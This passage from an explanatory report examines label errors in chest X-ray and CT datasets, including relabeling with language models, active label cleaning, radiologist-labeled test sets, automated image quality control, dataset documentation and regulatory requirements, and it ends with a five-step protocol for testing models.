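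The two sets agreed on 96.4% of labels, with a kappa of 0.884, leaving nearly 16,000 disagreements. About a third concern lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), where agreement was only 79.4%. Some of the old labels marked it as present when the report mentioned only small nodes. Radiologists sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of the 99 lymphadenopathy disputes they settled, and in 72 of 97 disputes over other categories. Accepting all of GPT-5.4's changes in those other categories would have introduced about one new error for every three it fixed, so experts still have to check them.

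To measure the overall gain, radiologists labeled 100 randomly chosen reports themselves:

| Labels | Average F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Existing CT-RATE labels | 0.938 | 0.923 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.951 | 0.940 |
| Majority vote of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.960 | 0.951 |

The improvement is small because the existing labels were already good. Cleaning would probably improve MIMIC-CXR more, since radiologists in the Med-PaLM 2 review agreed with the old label in only 19% of disagreements. But the CT-RATE study didn't train or test any image model on the cleaned labels, so it doesn't show how much the cleaning would change a model's score. Its most useful result may be the discovery of one badly defined category.

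A language model that is usually right can still produce a poor reference standard for a rare disease. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a perfect diagnostic model scored against imperfect labels. In one case, 1,000 of 10,000 patients had the disease. The labels found all of them but also marked 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients as ill. The perfect model then appeared to miss nearly half of the cases:

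observed sensitivity = 1,000 / (1,000 + 900) = 53%

(The paper's abstract gives the false positive rate as 5%, but that would produce a sensitivity of 69%.)

About 4% of MIMIC-CXR studies are labeled positive for pneumothorax. If that is its true frequency, wrongly labeling 2% of the other studies positive would lower a perfect model's observed sensitivity to 68%. For rare conditions, avoiding false positives should therefore be the top priority when writing the language model's instructions. The CT-RATE prompt had the models count possible and suspected findings as present, which makes false positives more likely.

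Even perfect reading of the reports cannot recover what they leave out. When a radiologist labelled the Stanford studies from the impression sections of their reports, the labels omitted two thirds of the enlarged hearts seen on the images. A language model that read the impressions equally well would miss the same ones. Giving it the findings sections too would recover some of them, but if a report never mentions the heart, someone has to look at the image again.

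### Choosing which images to recheck

Looking again at every image would take radiologists far too long. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, propose a way to spend a fixed number of expert opinions where they will correct the most labels:

1. Train a classifier on the existing labels, errors included.
2. Use its predictions to give every image a priority score.
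3. Show the images with the highest scores to experts. Each image goes to one expert after another until one label has more votes than any other, counting the old label as a vote.
4. Rank the remaining images again, if desired after retraining the classifier on the corrected labels, and continue until the budget runs out.

The priority score is the classifier's surprise at the existing label minus its uncertainty about the image:

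priority = −ln(probability of the existing label) − entropy of the prediction

Entropy is highest when the classifier considers all labels equally likely. Suppose three images all have the label "no pneumonia":

| Predicted chance of pneumonia | Surprise | Entropy | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

The first label is probably a mistake that a couple of experts can correct. The second image may be hard to read, and could need many opinions to reach a majority. The third label is probably right. With only two possible labels, subtracting the entropy doesn't change the order of images whose labels the classifier rates as more likely wrong than right. The team found that subtracting it made little difference for X-rays and omitted that step for them.

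The method was tested on 26,684 ChestX-ray14 images that radiologists had relabeled for the 2018 RSNA pneumonia competition. The original software labels were often wrong by the radiologists' standard. The radiologists saw a pneumonia-like opacity on 367 (45%) of the 808 images labeled "pneumonia" and on 8% of those labeled "no finding".

The team treated the radiologists' labels as correct and built a noisy set from the software labels and some random changes, so that 12.6% were wrong. The method needed only a third as many opinions as choosing images at random to raise the share of correct labels from 87.4% to 90%, a modest improvement of about 700 labels. The test was a simulation, in which a program generated the new opinions from the confidence that the original readers had recorded.

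The method may miss errors that follow a pattern, as Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge. If reports regularly omit an enlarged heart and the classifier learns that pattern, it gives those images a low priority. Bernhardt and colleagues also found that the method works about as well at higher error rates, but only if, on average, each class is labeled correctly more often than it is confused with another. Stanford's labels for enlarged hearts don't meet that condition.

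The same paper has good evidence for cleaning test labels before training labels. In an experiment with everyday photographs, two classifiers had true accuracies of 69.9% and 65.8%. The team then made 40% of the test labels wrong in ways that depended on the image:

| Test labels | Better classifier | Worse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 69.9% | 65.8% |
| 40% wrong | 45.9% | 46.5% |
| After rechecking 10% of the images | 50.0% | 49.9% |
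| After rechecking 20% | 55.9% | 55.3% |

The worse classifier scored higher on the noisy labels, so a developer would have chosen it. Rechecking a tenth of the images was enough to remove that lead. When the label errors were unrelated to the image, the classifiers were ranked correctly even before any rechecking.

Cleaning the training labels raised one network's accuracy from 64.1% to at most 70.9%. Pretraining the network on unlabeled images raised it to 78.7% without any cleaning, and cleaning then added only 1.6 points. Developers of X-ray models can also pretrain on unlabeled images, so they may gain little from cleaning their training labels.

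The team adds that the classifier used to choose which test labels to recheck should be trained only on the test set and should not be one of the models under comparison. Otherwise the choice of corrections could favor that model.

### Small test sets labeled by radiologists

A team can also skip the old labels and have radiologists label a small test set from the images. The main examples differ in how many people read each image and what happened when they disagreed:

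| Test set | Size | Readers per image | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert validation | 200 studies, 234 images | 3 | Majority vote |
| CheXpert test | 500 studies, 668 images | 5 | Majority vote |
| VinDr-CXR test | 3,000 images | 5 | Consensus |
| Cambridge, 2026 | 650 images | 2 | Senior radiologist decided |
| MIMIC-CXR, relabeled in 2026 | 735 images | 2 | Positive if either reader marked it |

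The CheXpert figures come from *Structured dataset documentation* (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021). The radiologists who labeled CheXpert could also answer "uncertain likely", which counted as present, or "uncertain unlikely", which counted as absent, so every study they read has a definite label. Three more radiologists labeled the 500 test studies to give a human score to compare with the models' scores.

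With five readers, one person's habits matter less than in the two sets from 2026, where a single reader often decided the label.

Small sets also make it practical to have several people read each study. Five readers reviewing 500 studies each would produce 2,500 readings. Having one person read every study in MIMIC-CXR would take 227,835 readings, about 91 times as many, and would still give only one opinion per study.

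A small test set has a wider margin of error, but this margin is often smaller than the error the set avoids. If 100 of 500 patients have a disease and a model's true AUROC is 0.90, the margin is about 0.04 either way. The hypothetical label errors used earlier would lower the same model's measured AUROC to 0.78, however many studies the test included.

This argument fails for rare conditions. CheXpert's validation set has eight images with pneumothorax, eight with pneumonia, one with a lung lesion and none with a fracture. If a model misses one more pneumothorax, its sensitivity for that condition drops by 12.5 percentage points. Developers can add positive cases, but they then have to recalculate the positive predictive value for a realistic share of patients with the condition.

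Expert labels are still imperfect because experts disagree, and those who see only an image lack the patient's history. A public test set can also end up in a model's training data. Stanford at first prevented this by keeping its 500 test studies private and scoring other teams' models itself, but that approach requires someone to keep running the tests.

### Automated quality control

Better labels don't fix faults in the images, such as writing on the X-ray or a wrongly recorded view. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoQC, free software from the AIX-COVNET research collaboration. It evens out the brightness of images from different machines, paints over text and markers to match the background, crops empty borders and corrects rotation. It also identifies the view and scores image quality. Depending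 on the settings, it excludes doubtful images or marks them for a person to review.

The project used one X-ray from each of 21,862 patients, from 39 centers in seven countries. The team developed the software on two collections, from the United Kingdom and the Valencia region of Spain, and kept three others for testing. The 39 centers therefore include those that supplied the development data. The main results were:

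| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing text and markers | Complete in 97% of the images that had any |
| Painting inside the lungs by mistake | 0.47% of images |
| Cropping | 57% of images cropped, none wrongly |
| Recognizing poor-quality images | Sensitivity 34.0%, specificity 96.7% |

The software missed most poor-quality images because it didn't recognize scratches and missing pixels, which were common in one of the test collections. When the team left out images with those faults, the software found all the other poor-quality images, which had problems such as blurring or low contrast.

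Removing the text made one kind of model more reliable. A classifier trained on the original images to recognize frontal views did significantly worse once the text was gone, so it had partly relied on it. One trained on cleaned images did well. Selby and colleagues didn't report a similar test with disease models, for which the benefit may be smaller. Removing the text also leaves in place the other clues to the hospital that Zech and colleagues found throughout the image.

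The project also shows why software should check the image as well as the metadata. A text field describing the image series gave the view for only 56.5% of the X-rays, and for 2.9% of those it would have led a user to classify a lateral image as frontal.

AutoQC took about 17 seconds per image on a system with 100 processors and a graphics processor. At that rate, processing all of MIMIC-CXR would take 74 days. If its rate of mistakes inside the lungs were the same there, it would damage about 1,800 images, so users should keep the original images. Selby and colleagues recommend testing the software on MIMIC-CXR and adjusting it if it does worse there.

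### Datasheets and other documentation

A datasheet answers a standard list of questions about a dataset, including why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, and who maintains it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They concede that datasheets take time to write and that a dataset's makers can't foresee every use.

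Two years after CheXpert's release, Garbin and colleagues, including three of its makers, wrote a datasheet for it. Answering the datasheet's standard questions brought out facts that matter for testing models, including that about 15% of the patients supplied half of the training images and that users can't find out which machine took an image. CheXpert also had no list of known errors, no plan for updates and no commitment to keep older versions available. MIMIC-CXR does better on maintenance, because PhysioNet publishes numbered versions with release notes.

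A datasheet is useful only if its answers are accurate. In their datasheet for CheXpert, Garbin and colleagues answered no when asked whether anyone could identify individuals from the data, even by combining them with other data. But Packhäuser and colleagues built a patient-matching network that also works on CheXpert, so someone with a named X-ray of a patient might find that patient in the dataset.

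The STANDING Together recommendations cover in more detail who is missing from health data and why. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 194 people from 25 countries voted on draft items in online surveys, and 26 people then settled the final wording at a meeting. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them.

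Several of the recommendations would have helped users of MIMIC-CXR. Under them, dataset makers should report how much information is missing, why, and whether it is missing more often for some groups. For MIMIC-CXR, this would mean explaining why so many images have no record of race. Dataset makers should also describe every change to the original data and the reason for it. Anyone who derives a new dataset can refer to the documentation of the old one if it is still accurate for the new data. The recommendations are voluntary, although regulators and funders may choose to require them. The participants agreed on them by vote, but the study didn't test whether following them improves datasets.

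*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) provides the best evidence that documentation changes behavior. Machine learning engineers thought aloud while working with unfamiliar face-recognition data. Those with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those without one, and relied on it heavily to understand the problems. Boyd did not measure whether the engineers built better models, and they may have read more carefully than usual because they knew a researcher was listening.

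People can also use a dataset without reading its documentation. MIMIC-CXR's makers published how they selected the patients, but at least two later papers still called them an intensive care group. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) found that only about 2% of dataset descriptions on the sharing platform Hugging Face even have a section on what to consider when using the data.

Yesil (2026), in *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable*, describes a newer, more technical checklist called TRAM-AI, which was introduced in a paper in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. It has 14 items agreed on by 33 experts. Of the ten public datasets it was tried on, nine met the requirements for de-identification and for linking images to patients, three had standardized labels for the training and test sets, and one offered an automatic check for damaged files. "Unusable"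 is too strong a word for these results, since researchers can split the data themselves if it includes patient numbers. The results Yesil gives concern how the files are organized, so a dataset could do well on them and still have many wrong disease labels.

### What regulators ask for

Companies that sell medical AI in the European Union also have legal duties. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, as is the case for most diagnostic software. The company must document where its data came from and how it labeled and cleaned them, and must examine them for bias. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. As adopted, the Act applies these rules to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this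 until August 2028 at the latest, so the date may have changed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets different requirements for different types of device. In 2018, it created a category for software that moves urgent images, such as those showing a suspected pneumothorax, to the front of the radiologist's queue. Since then, companies have had to test such software on enough cases from important patient groups and types of equipment to estimate its performance in each. FDA guidance is not binding, but in a January 2025 draft covering AI devices more generally, the agency recommends that companies describe the source of their data, how they established the reference standard and how they kept test data separate from development data.

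These duties apply to the company selling the device, not to the makers of a public research dataset. Neither set of rules requires labels from a specific number of radiologists. But a company that tested its product only against MIMIC-CXR's software-generated labels would struggle to argue that its test data were as free of errors as possible.

### A protocol for testing a model

A team that wants to test a chest X-ray model on MIMIC-CXR can guard against many of the known problems in five steps:

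1. **Keep patients apart.** Use the official split, and make sure that no test patient's images were in the data used for pretraining. If the model also receives hospital records, run the lookup-table test that Bui and colleagues used, to see whether it could score well just by recognizing patients.
2. **State the reference standard.** Give the dataset version, the labeler, the section of the report it read, and how the team counted uncertain and blank labels. For image-derived labels, give the number of readers, what information they had and how they settled disagreements.
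3. **Score the model against more than one reference.** Use report-derived and image-derived labels for the same studies, and publish both results. If two models change places, don't claim that either is better.
4. **Test on data from another hospital.** Choose a set with image-derived labels, such as CheXpert's 500 test studies, and fix the threshold beforehand. Report sensitivity, specificity and the number of positive cases for each condition, so that readers can see which results rest on a handful of patients.
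5. **Calculate margins of error by patient.** Resample whole patients, not single studies, as Shahid and Iqbal did. To compare two models, give the margin for the difference between their scores.
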